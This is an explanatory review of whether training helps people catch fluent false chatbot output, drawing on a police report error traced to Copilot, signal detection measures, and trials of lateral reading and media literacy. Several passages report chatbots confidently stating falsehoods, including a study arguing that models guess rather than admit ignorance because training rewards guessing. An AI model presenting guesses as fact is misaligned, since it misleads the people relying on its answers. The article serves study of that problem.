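# Can ordinary people be trained to catch plausible but false AI output?

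## What it means to detect a false statement, and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, compose answers by producing likely continuations of text. Some of those answers contain false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as the true ones. These statements are commonly called hallucinations, but "fluent model errors" is more exact because the error does not involve anything like perception. Most people who read chatbot answers are not experts in the subject, which raises the question of whether training could help them detect these errors. Researchers have long studied a related problem, false news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, counted more than 4,000 scientific articles on false news since the 2016 US presidential election. Many experiments in that field test ways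 to help people recognise it better.

A case from English policing shows the kind of false statement a reader may have to detect. In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report for the committee that advises Birmingham on the safety of public events. The committee was about to reconsider its advice to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa. According to the report, the club had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United in the group stage of the Europa Conference League, but no such match took place. The chief constable told inspectors and members of parliament that the force had not used AI for the report. But Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, told the home secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that another interviewee had traced the sentence to a search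 with Microsoft Copilot. The chief constable later conceded this in a letter to MPs, as Computing reported in *West Midlands police admit AI error*. By August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), was investigating an allegation that a staff member had taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings.

The false sentence includes a date, an opponent, a competition and the stage of that competition. Nothing in it looks odd, so a reader who does not follow football has no reason to doubt it. Could a course have taught that reader to catch it?

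Chatbots still make such errors. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four major chatbots, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They argue that models guess because training and testing reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, much as a multiple-choice exam does.

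### Truth and authorship

Judging whether a statement is true is a different task from guessing whether a machine wrote it. Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the police report, and on his evidence only the one about the West Ham match came from an AI tool. Another was that 5,000 police officers had been deployed around a match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. A reader who could perfectly identify machine-written text might have caught one error and missed the other seven. Such a reader could just as easily reject true statements because a machine wrote them, since much of what a chatbot writes is true.

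Detecting false statements is easy to confuse with detecting AI because researchers score both tasks with the same mathematics. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants worked with teammates and then judged whether each was a human or an AI. A participant could identify every teammate correctly and still believe everything the AI told them.

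Whether a false statement comes from a person or a model matters in one respect. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, points out that a model has no intent to deceive, whereas research on misinformation usually assumes a human communicator with beliefs and motives. Most training against false news was developed to counter human falsehoods, and only a test on errors that nobody intended can show whether it works on them.

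### Why counting catches is not enough

Counting the false statements people catch after a course is a poor way to test it. A course can raise the count by making people distrust everything, since someone who calls every statement false catches all the false ones.

*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched a short YouTube video about a manipulative technique, such as the false dichotomy, and then had to name the technique in a statement that used it. Viewers did better than people who had not seen the video. But every statement in the test was manipulative, so the test could not show whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation where there was none.

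Counting correct answers over a mix of true and false statements only partly measures how well people detect the false ones. As *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) notes, someone who believes everything can get the same score as someone who believes nothing.

A fair test needs both true and false statements, and it must measure two rates separately. The hit rate is the share of false statements that a person flags as false, and the false alarm rate is the share of true statements that they wrongly flag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, converts these rates into two more useful quantities. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue for applying them to judgements of truth in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

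Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", expresses how well a person tells false statements from true ones:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Response bias, written c, expresses how readily the person calls any statement false, whatever its truth:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. That position is the point with the given share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, larger shares give positive values and smaller shares give negative ones. The same change in share moves z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise from 50% to 60% increases z by 0.25, while a rise from 89% to 99% increases it by about 1.1. This is sensible because the last few errors are usually hard to catch.

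A d' of 0 means that the person flags true and false statements equally often, which is no better than guessing. In an example from Batailler and colleagues, someone with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% has a d' of 4.65. A perfect score would make d' infinite, so researchers adjust rates of 0 and 1 slightly before they calculate it. One common rule replaces them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. In a short test with four true and four false items, this rule limits d' to about 2.3, however good the reader is.

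When c is 0, a person misses false statements at the same rate as they flag true ones. A positive c means reluctance to flag, which here amounts to trust, and a negative c means suspicion. The original papers may code responses the other way round. Batailler and colleagues, for example, count a hit when someone calls true news true. This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive value in their paper indicates scepticism.

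### Two courses, one hit rate

Suppose a reader reviews 100 chatbot statements, 20 of which are false. Before training, the reader flags 8 of the false statements and 8 of the true ones. The reader then takes one of two courses and reviews a comparable set.

| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements flagged (of 20) | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| True statements flagged (of 80) | 8 | 8 | 18 |
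| Hit rate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| d' | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.01 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Courses A and B both raise the share of falsehoods a reader catches from 40% to 60%, but only course A makes the reader better at telling true statements from false ones. Course B leaves that ability, measured by d', almost unchanged (1.03 before, 1.01 after). The reader catches more falsehoods after course B because they are more willing to call any statement false.

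c fell after course A as well as course B, but for a different reason. Statements can be placed on a line according to how dubious they seem to the reader. True statements form a bell curve around 0, and false ones form a curve of the same width around d', further along. The reader flags any statement beyond some threshold. Before training, the threshold is 1.28, which only 10% of true statements exceed. Course A left the threshold there but made false statements seem more dubious, which moved their curve further along the line. That also moved the midpoint between the two curves, and c fell because it is the distance from the threshold to that midpoint. Course B left the curves where they were and lowered the threshold to about 0.76. To tell whether a course made readers more suspicious in general, one therefore has to check d' and the false alarm rate as well as c.

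Course B brought 4 more catches and 10 more false alarms, a trade that a reader might accept if a missed error would be a disaster and a needless check takes only a minute. But the reader could have made the same trade without the course, by deciding to flag more statements. Course B also lowered the reader's accuracy from 80 correct judgments out of 100 to 74, while a reader who flagged nothing at all would still get 80. The rarer false statements are, the worse this trade becomes. The long dispute over prebunking, which means showing people a weakened example of a misleading argument and its refutation in advance, is about whether it works like course A or like course B.

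Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that a person may not apply the same threshold to every claim. People accept claims that suit their views on weaker evidence than claims that do not, a tendency known as myside bias. A course could do good by narrowing that gap, or harm by widening it, without changing the overall d' or c. Myside bias may have played a part in the Birmingham case, since Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the visiting fans had shaped the police assessment.

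### Discernment, and why it can mislead

Many experiments ask people to rate each item on a scale, say from 1 for unreliable to 7 for reliable. The usual summary is discernment, the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones. This difference seems unaffected by a general rise in suspicion, which should lower both averages equally.

It often does not cancel. In the example above, suppose a statement scores 1 if the reader accepts it and 0 if the reader flags it. Discernment is then the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. It is 0.30 before training, 0.50 after course A, and 0.375 after course B, even though course B taught nothing.

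Higham and colleagues show the same fault on a seven-point scale. They modelled raters whose impressions of true and false news always lay one standard deviation apart. This kept the raters' real ability constant while the modellers changed how they used the scale. Raters who spread their answers over all seven points scored 0.997 for discernment. Those who demanded more evidence for every point on the scale scored 1.184, and those who mostly gave 1s and 7s scored 2.180, more than double the first figure. Higham's own marking changed in a similar way when he moved from Canada to Britain. He had to lower his average essay mark from about 70% to 62%, though his opinion of the essays had not changed.

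The proposed remedy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true item seems truer to the person than a randomly chosen false one. It equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three kinds of rater. A reported gain in discernment is some evidence of skill, particularly when ratings of true items hold steady, but it is weaker evidence than a gain in d' or AUC. Many trials report only discernment.

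*The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* presents a related measure that scores recognition of real news and recognition of fake news separately, along with distrust and naivety, because two courses can raise discernment equally in different ways.

### Relying on a model too much or too little

Studies of people who work with AI advice use different terms for the same two rates. Over-reliance is accepting a model's wrong answer, and its rate is 1 minus the hit rate. Under-reliance is rejecting a model's right answer, and its rate is the false alarm rate.

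Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong. The students accepted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, for a hit rate of 47.9%, and rejected 28.5% of the right ones, which is the false alarm rate. Here too, the coding varies between papers. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave students a chatbot that sometimes answered quiz questions falsely, such as by crediting Hearst Castle to an invented Italian immigrant who died penniless. They count agreement with a correct answer as a hit and agreement with a false one as a false alarm, so a high false alarm rate means over-reliance.

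Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it, and a person who detects one may know only that something is wrong. The students in Puppart and Aru's study rejected wrong advice 69 times but then found the correct answer only 22 times, which is little better than guessing among the four options they had.

### The size of an effect and the design of a trial

To compare trials that use different tests, researchers convert results into an effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If trained people average 14 points on a test, untrained people average 12 and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 69% of untrained people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's d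 is different from d', which measures how well one person or group separates true statements from false ones. A trial can report a Cohen's d for the difference in d' between trained and untrained people.

Pfänder and Altay pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found a large d of 1.12. This d measures the gap between people's accuracy ratings of true and false news, not the effect of training, and it means that people who judge headlines in a study already do so fairly well. They also lean towards doubt, as they were better at rating false news as false than true news as true (d of 0.32). A course that only teaches more scepticism would push such people further in that direction, at least where news is concerned, although the reader in the worked example leans the other way.

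How much a trial proves depends on how people were assigned to the trained group. In an individually randomized trial, chance alone decides each person's group. Puppart and Aru did this, assigning each student to read either a longer text about ChatGPT or a short control text. With enough people, the groups then differ only in the training, so any difference in results beyond what chance would produce must come from the training.

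School courses rarely allow that, since a teacher cannot easily give a lesson to half a class, and pupils share what they learn. Researchers randomize whole classes or schools instead. The comparison remains fair, but each pupil adds less information, because classmates share a teacher and resemble one another. If 1,000 pupils sit in 40 classes of 25, and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, they provide about as much information as 294 pupils randomized individually. An analysis that ignores this will too often find significant effects where none exist.

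In a non-random comparison, something other than chance sorts people into groups. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Knowledge might explain the difference, but the knowledgeable clinicians might equally have been more confident, more experienced or more stubborn. Comparing the same people before and after a course, with no untrained group, has a different weakness, because people may do better on a second test merely from having taken the first. Higham and colleagues describe a before-and-after test of *Bad News*, an online game meant to protect players against fake news. Players rated seven fake posts and two true ones. Ratings of both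 kinds fell after the game, but ratings of the fake posts fell more. With only two true posts, the test's results on false alarms depend on the peculiarities of those two.

### What people say they know and what they mean to do

Some trials measure only whether participants feel better informed, trust AI less, or intend to check its output more, without having them judge any true or false statements. These outcomes are easy to collect and tend to make the course look more effective than it is.

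Puppart and Aru collected both self-ratings and puzzle results. Students who read the longer text rated themselves better informed than the control group about how to use ChatGPT wisely (d of 0.76) and about how it works (d of 0.70). On the puzzles, they accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but with only 36 students, chance could easily produce a gap that size. They also rejected right recommendations almost twice as often as the control group (36.8% against 19.1%). The self-ratings alone would have made the lesson look successful, but the puzzle results showed no clear benefit, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

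People's willingness to share claims is also a poor measure of their ability to detect false ones. Gawronski and colleagues report a study in which American partisans judged whether political claims were true and whether they would share them. Their truth judgments were quite accurate, but they were as willing to share false claims as true ones, even though they were choosier about sharing than about believing. A course that made people share less would therefore reduce the number of falsehoods they passed on, but might not make them any better at spotting them.

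## Lateral reading: checking a claim by leaving the page

Professional fact checkers judge an unfamiliar website mostly by leaving it to see what other sources say about it. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate live websites while thinking aloud: ten fact checkers from news and political fact-checking organisations, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Most of the historians and students read vertically, which means they stayed on the page and judged it by its contents and appearance. The fact checkers read laterally. After a quick glance, they opened new browser tabs to research the site, and only then came back to read it.

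One task was to compare articles about bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians had broken away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and had perhaps 200 to 500 members. The College's article advised schools not to focus anti-bullying programmes on any particular group, and implied that programmes for gay pupils were special treatment.

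All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Seven historians took the references at the end of the College's article as a sign of quality. One student saw the ".org" in the address and guessed that a government agency might have subsidised the site. The fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. Nine of the 25 students never left it, and the rest took 100 seconds on average.

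The historians read sources for a living, so poor reading skills can hardly explain their mistakes. The comparison shows how skilled people check claims, but it included only ten fact checkers and leaves open whether anyone else can learn to do the same. Fact checkers also know which outlets to trust and how to word a search, and opening new tabs may help much less without that knowledge.

### The steps, and one check from start to finish

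In another task, participants evaluated an article on minimumwage.com that argued that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, food would cost more and jobs would disappear. A fact checker whom Wineburg and McGrew call Checker A completed every step of lateral reading in a little over two minutes.

1. Stop. She glanced at the article for six seconds and did not read it. Stopping gives readers a chance to notice that they do not know the source before its arguments begin to persuade them.
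2. Open new tabs. The site's "About" page named the Employment Policies Institute as its parent. She opened the institute's own website in a second tab, found only a bland description ("This is profoundly not helpful") and searched for the institute's name in a third.
3. Find out who is behind the source. She looked over the search results before clicking, a habit known as click restraint, and skipped the first four. She chose an entry on SourceWatch, which described the institute as one of several front groups that a public relations firm had created.
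4. Look for better coverage. Rather than rely on SourceWatch, she followed its citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name. A *New York Times* reporter had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office there.
5. Return or leave. She went back to the article knowing that the institute's staff worked for the public relations firm. A reader who has learned enough to dismiss a source can skip this step and look elsewhere.

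All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm, Berman and Company, which lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Six historians and 40% of the students also did so, most of them after the researchers had told them that someone else paid for the site. One historian tried to read laterally, but she typed only the site's name into Google, with a stray space, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

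Checker A established that the article came from lobbyists. That is a good reason to distrust it, but it doesn't settle whether higher wages would cost American jobs, because lobbyists are sometimes right. Lateral reading is therefore mainly a test of sources. To test a claim, a reader has to use the fourth step and look for the same claim in better places, or trace a quotation or photograph to its original. The third step may reveal very little about a chatbot answer, so the reader has to check the claim itself. A police officer who knew that Copilot had produced the sentence about West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv still wouldn't have known whether the match took place, but could have found out from a list of West Ham's fixtures.

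### Teaching it in class

Without training, very few teenagers leave a page to check its claims. *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* describes a test of 3,446 American high school students who had a live internet connection. When asked to investigate a website about climate science, 96% never learned of its ties to the fossil fuel industry.

The Stanford researchers turned the fact checkers' habits into lessons, which became part of the Stanford History Education Group's *Civic Online Reasoning* curriculum, developed with support from Google.org. They piloted six lessons with 441 students, who scored higher afterwards. The researchers concluded that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues then tested the revised lessons in a city school district (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2021). Teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months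 of a compulsory government course. The trial compared 271 students who took the lessons with 228 in regular classes.

A sample lesson that Wineburg and colleagues published shows how the course tries to avoid teaching mere suspicion. The teacher first judges the Against Malaria Foundation's website by its looks, and it seems doubtful because it has a plain design, a ".com" address and red buttons asking for money. The students then search in groups and find that it is a well-respected charity, which a student who had only learned to doubt more would get wrong. The class next looks at a tweet about health from Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. He seems a solid source until the students discover that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned him in three different years about illegal claims for his products.

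Some summaries of the trial describe matched groups and others a cluster-randomized trial, but the two descriptions are compatible, and the abstract by Wineburg and colleagues uses both terms. *A 'Good News' Story* (Sawchuk, 2020) reports that the six high schools in the study formed pairs with broadly similar demographics, and that the researchers randomly assigned half of the schools, rather than individual students, to use the lessons.

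Six schools is a very small number to randomize. If one school from each pair was picked at random for the lessons, only eight assignments were possible. Even if the lessons were useless, the trained school would come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight. A significance test can give stronger evidence than that only by using differences among classes or students within the schools. The design is better than a matched comparison without randomization, but much weaker than one that randomized 499 students individually.

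In the early results Sawchuk reported, students who took the lessons gained about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale, while other students gained just over 0.5. Black students and those who did not speak English at home appeared to gain less. The people who wrote the curriculum also ran the trial, which is another reason to repeat it independently.

Some of that gain could come from students simply becoming more suspicious. In several tasks, the right answer was to doubt the source, such as an anonymous photograph that supposedly showed the effects of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on plants. Other tasks were harder to pass through suspicion alone because students had to pick the better of two sources, such as a well-sourced Wikipedia entry on gun control and a page on Duke University's website that carried a National Rifle Association polemic.

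### How many students pick up the habit

In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) measured more directly how often students leave the page, which a higher score does not show. The study took place at a public university in the Digital Polarization Initiative, an effort by American colleges to teach lateral reading. Four instructors each taught a first-year civics course, including the lessons in some of their classes but not in others. Both conditions therefore had the same teachers, but students were not randomly assigned.

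The 136 students in the trained classes had six class sessions on the method and three online homework assignments. They learned to look for trusted work on a topic, find the original version of a claim or photograph, investigate the source, and start again if a search didn't help. The other 94 students took the usual civics course.

Before and after the lessons, all students judged four online items and explained their judgments. One item was a clinic's article promoting baking soda as a cancer treatment. Another was a news story headlined "School District Arms Students with Rocks", which deserved at least moderate trust. Students received the top score of 4 on an item only if they searched elsewhere and reached the right level of trust, so a student who rejected everything could not have earned a 4 on the news story.

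Both groups averaged about 1.2 before the lessons. Afterwards the trained students averaged 2.22 and the untrained students 1.15. The effect is very large, with a Cohen's d of about 1.5. Part of the reason is that the untrained students' scores varied little, since almost none of them searched and almost all of them scored about 1.

On average, trained students earned the top score on only 1.07 of the four items, compared with 0.03 for untrained students. They did best on the news stories, where 43.7% succeeded, and worst on claims from advocacy groups, where 14.2% did. Of the 136 trained students, 53 (39%) did not successfully read laterally on any item. Some of them may have searched but drawn the wrong conclusion, so the share who never left the page could be somewhat lower.

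The scoring may also exaggerate the difference between the groups, because it depended on what students wrote when they explained their level of trust. Trained students knew that the exercise was about searching and had the vocabulary to describe it, while an untrained student could have looked something up and not thought to mention it.

Students' reports of their own habits were a poor guide to their performance. Before the course, they reported using lateral reading strategies somewhere between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% used one successfully on at least one of the four items. Trained students who succeeded at least once had attempted more homework assignments on average (2.23) than those who never did (1.81). Practice may have helped, or diligent students may simply do more homework and take more care on tests.

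Other teaching trials had similar results. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, found that college students read laterally more often after an online course than before it. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, taught 2,278 middle and high school students and compared 316 of them with 287 untrained students who had the same teachers.

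We can learn little from these scores about how people reached their answers. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), a classroom study in the *American Educational Research Journal*, examines how students reason about digital sources and claims during lateral reading lessons. Credibility is about whether a source deserves trust, and corroboration is about whether other sources support what it says.

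Brodsky and colleagues quote answers from their college students that show why the difference matters. One student checked a report on the website Big League Politics that a child's skull had turned up at a sex-trafficking site in Tucson. The student learned from Wikipedia that employees of Breitbart News had founded the website, which was a reason for suspicion but didn't settle whether the story was true. The student settled that by searching for the headline and finding that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated the story false. Another student, who was checking the story about the rocks, looked for corroboration straight away and found other news organisations reporting the same thing.

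### A tip instead of a course

Most adults will never take a six-hour course, so a shorter version would be useful even if it did much less. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, tested a pop-up that people read in about 11 seconds. Its advice was to look for information on other websites and look past the first search results.

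Each participant then saw one Facebook-style post about climate change, COVID-19 or nutrition, and rated its scientific validity on a six-point scale. They could leave the page to investigate. The researchers randomly chose who saw the pop-up and who would have their £0.70 fee doubled for a correct answer. They analysed data from 2,384 people in the first experiment and 3,003 in the second, all recruited in the UK.

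In the first experiment, the pop-up made no difference to how many people judged the post correctly (78.1% with it and 78.2% without). One reason was that people relied on names they knew. Two of the posts described the same scientific article in similar words, but 90.7% of participants judged the claim correctly when it came from BBC News, compared with 77.3% when it came from the *Daily Mail*. Only 6.7% of those who saw the pop-up used its techniques on a post from a trusted source, while 20% used them when the source was unknown.

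Panizza and colleagues therefore used only little-known sources in the second experiment. They also included a group that received both the pop-up and the offer of money. Half of the posts were valid and half invalid, so participants could not raise their overall score by distrusting every post.

Without any help, 64.6% of participants judged the post correctly. The share was 66.2% with the pop-up, 71.2% with the offer of money and 72.9% with both. On the six-point accuracy score, those gains correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.08, 0.18 and 0.24. The pop-up's effect is so small that its statistical significance depends on whether the analysis allows for differences between posts.

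The pop-up increased people's use of the techniques more than the offer of money did, but the money improved their accuracy more. People who saw only the pop-up spent a median of 34 seconds on the post, one second longer than people who had no help, while those offered only money spent 48. Many people seem able to follow a tip about searching without putting much effort into what they find.

### When searching makes people believe more

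The most serious evidence against telling people to search is *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). In five experiments, the researchers asked Americans to judge whether popular news articles were true, mostly within two or three days of publication, and encouraged or required some participants to search online first. Six professional fact checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

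Searching raised belief in false or misleading articles every time. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of ratings that were "true".

| Experiment | Design | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3 | Same people before and after searching, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
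| 4 | Same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
| 5 | Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer in the other direction.

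The last column shows that searching also made people more willing to believe true articles, so part of its effect was to make them more trusting in general. The gap between belief in true articles and belief in false ones widened slightly in experiments 1 and 5 and narrowed in the other three. The experiments therefore consistently show that searching leads people to accept more falsehoods, but they don't consistently show that it makes people worse at telling true from false.

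Aslett and colleagues attribute the rise in false belief to data voids, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material. Reliable outlets may ignore a new false story, and fact checkers need days or weeks to publish a correction, if they ever do. Meanwhile, low-quality sites copy the story from one another. Someone who searches for it finds several pages that agree and takes them for independent confirmation.

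The fifth experiment recorded people's search results. Among those who searched about a false article, 38% had at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites (d = 0.29), but not among those who saw only very reliable ones (d = 0.01). People were not randomly assigned their results, so this difference is consistent with unreliable results raising belief but does not prove it.

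The wording of a search greatly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable result, while searches with "famine" alone returned none. More generally, 77% of searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

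### What advocates of lateral reading can reply

Advocates can point out that Aslett and colleagues told people to search but did not teach them how. Pasting a headline into Google resembles the mistake of the historian who searched for minimumwage.com and got its owner's pages. Lateral reading lessons teach people to investigate the publisher, look over the results before clicking and start again when a search goes badly. In the study, people with better digital skills were less likely to paste in the headline or address.

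Better search terms would solve only part of the problem, though. People searched for a headline or address in about 9% of searches, which on the figures above would account for roughly a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site. Good results also seem to have prevented harm, but people who saw only very reliable results were no more likely to reject a false article than people who had not searched at all.

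Searching does not always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after an internet search, and the average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But these viewers had not found the videos very credible to begin with. The study also had no comparison group that rated the videos twice without searching, so some of the fall may have had another cause.

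The teaching trials offer advocates better support, since trained students reached more correct judgments. But their test items were mostly easier to check than a two-day-old article. The student who looked up the skull in Tucson found that Snopes already had a page about it, and Panizza and colleagues chose posts whose claims someone had already verified or debunked. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to teach one group lateral reading, tell another only to search, and give both the same new articles, some true and some false, before any fact checker had written about them.

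## Short tips and media literacy courses

Most training for the public is less demanding than lateral reading. Short tips list warning signs, such as a shocking headline, while media literacy courses teach more generally how news and social media work. With either, readers mostly judge the item in front of them. *Information resilience* (2026), a framework from Australia's National Science and Technology Council, similarly puts verification under one heading and media and digital literacy, which is about understanding, under another.

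Simple rules are attractive because people can apply them in a moment. People who scroll through a news feed see far too many stories to research each one, as Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) point out in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. But rules about appearance help only where false items look different from true ones. The invented West Ham match in the police report, for example, had no shocking headline to mark it as false.

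### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

In April 2017 Facebook began showing ten "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of news feeds in 14 countries. One told readers to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are. Guess and colleagues randomly assigned 4,907 Americans to see the tips or nothing, then asked them to rate the accuracy of headlines.

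People called 32% of false headlines accurate without the tips and 24% with them (a fall of 7 points before rounding). For headlines from mainstream outlets, the figures were 57% and 55%. The gap between the average accuracy ratings of the two kinds of headline widened by 0.146 points on a four-point scale. The researchers describe this as a 26.5% improvement in discernment, a large percentage because the original gap was only about half a point.

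If mainstream headlines count as true, these percentages give a hit rate that rose from 68% to 76% and a false alarm rate that rose from 43% to 45%. Based on those group averages, d' rose from 0.64 to 0.83, or slightly less allowing for rounding, and c fell from −0.15 to −0.29. Most of the fall in c occurred because false headlines seemed more dubious, since the threshold for flagging a headline moved by only about 0.05. The tips worked more like course A than course B, but the gain in d' was less than half that of course A.

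Only 66% of the people who saw the tips could answer questions about them afterwards. The estimated effect on ratings of false headlines was about 50% larger among those people than among everyone who saw the tips. In a second survey, typically 20 days later, only about a third of the gain in discernment remained. The tips had no measurable effect on how often people visited false news sites or fact-checking sites.

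In India, the researchers tested a version with six tips on two groups. In a highly educated online sample, discernment improved by about 17%, but the gain had disappeared by the second survey. The other group, surveyed face to face, came from a largely rural part of northern India where few people use social media. Their ratings of false and mainstream headlines did not measurably change.

### Longer training that did not work

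A few written tips may be too little for people with limited experience of the internet. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested an hour of in-person media literacy training in a field experiment with 1,224 people during India's 2019 elections. On average, the trained group became no better at identifying misinformation. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that suited their side, so the training may have increased the myside bias that Gawronski and colleagues warn about. Guess and colleagues had found no consistent sign of such an increase with the American tips.

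In *Countering misinformation on social media through educational interventions*, Ali and Qazi (2023) tested educational videos in urban Pakistan. A video with general advice about misinformation had no significant effect. When they added personal feedback on how each participant had previously dealt with fake news, identification of fake news improved by 0.14 standard deviations, a small gain.

*Critical thinking and misinformation vulnerability* reports that people in Colombia who watched a video were 4 percentage points less likely to consider fake headlines reliable. But when the headlines were politically neutral, trust fell by 7.4 points for fake ones and 5.1 points for true ones, so much of the video's effect was to make people more doubtful of headlines in general.

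Ten written tips helped Americans, but an hour with a trainer did not help Indians. The length of the training can't fully explain the difference, because the shorter training worked. Comprehension probably matters. Even in the educated Indian sample, only 28% answered all the questions about the tips correctly. Advice written for a Facebook feed may also mean little to someone who rarely uses social media, and it is hard to teach people to doubt their own party's stories during an election. But the trials differ in country, topic, teacher and test, and nobody has separated these explanations.

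van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, suggest that an hour may have been too short. They cite a meta-analysis of 28 health-related media literacy programmes in which those of five hours or more were more likely to work than those of under an hour. A classroom programme in the Indian state of Bihar that ran for months also had better results. The question matters for budgets as well as for science: according to Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), UNESCO ran 26 media literacy programmes in 2022 and 2023, covering 59 countries and regions, 54 of them in the Global South.

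### What the pooled results show

Huang, Jia and Yu (2024) give the most favourable summary in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, which pools 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. The overall Cohen's d was 0.60, but this averages very different outcomes, with effects of 0.27 for belief in misinformation, 0.76 for discernment and 1.04 for sharing.

The figure for sharing is weak evidence of whether people can detect falsehoods. It is also hard to reconcile with the American trial of Facebook's tips, which found no clear effect on people's willingness to share false news. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, however, found that brief tips generally improved the accuracy of what people said they would share. The other two figures are also inconclusive, because the one for belief covers only false items and discernment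 can rise without any gain in ability.

Huang and colleagues also found that courses with several sessions had larger effects than single sessions, and that college students gained more than adults recruited through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Effects were also larger in cultures with high "uncertainty avoidance", where people are less comfortable with ambiguity. These patterns are only hints about what makes training work, because nobody assigned people to be students or to live in a particular culture. Students, for instance, may do better because they are more likely to get a proper course and have a teacher watching.

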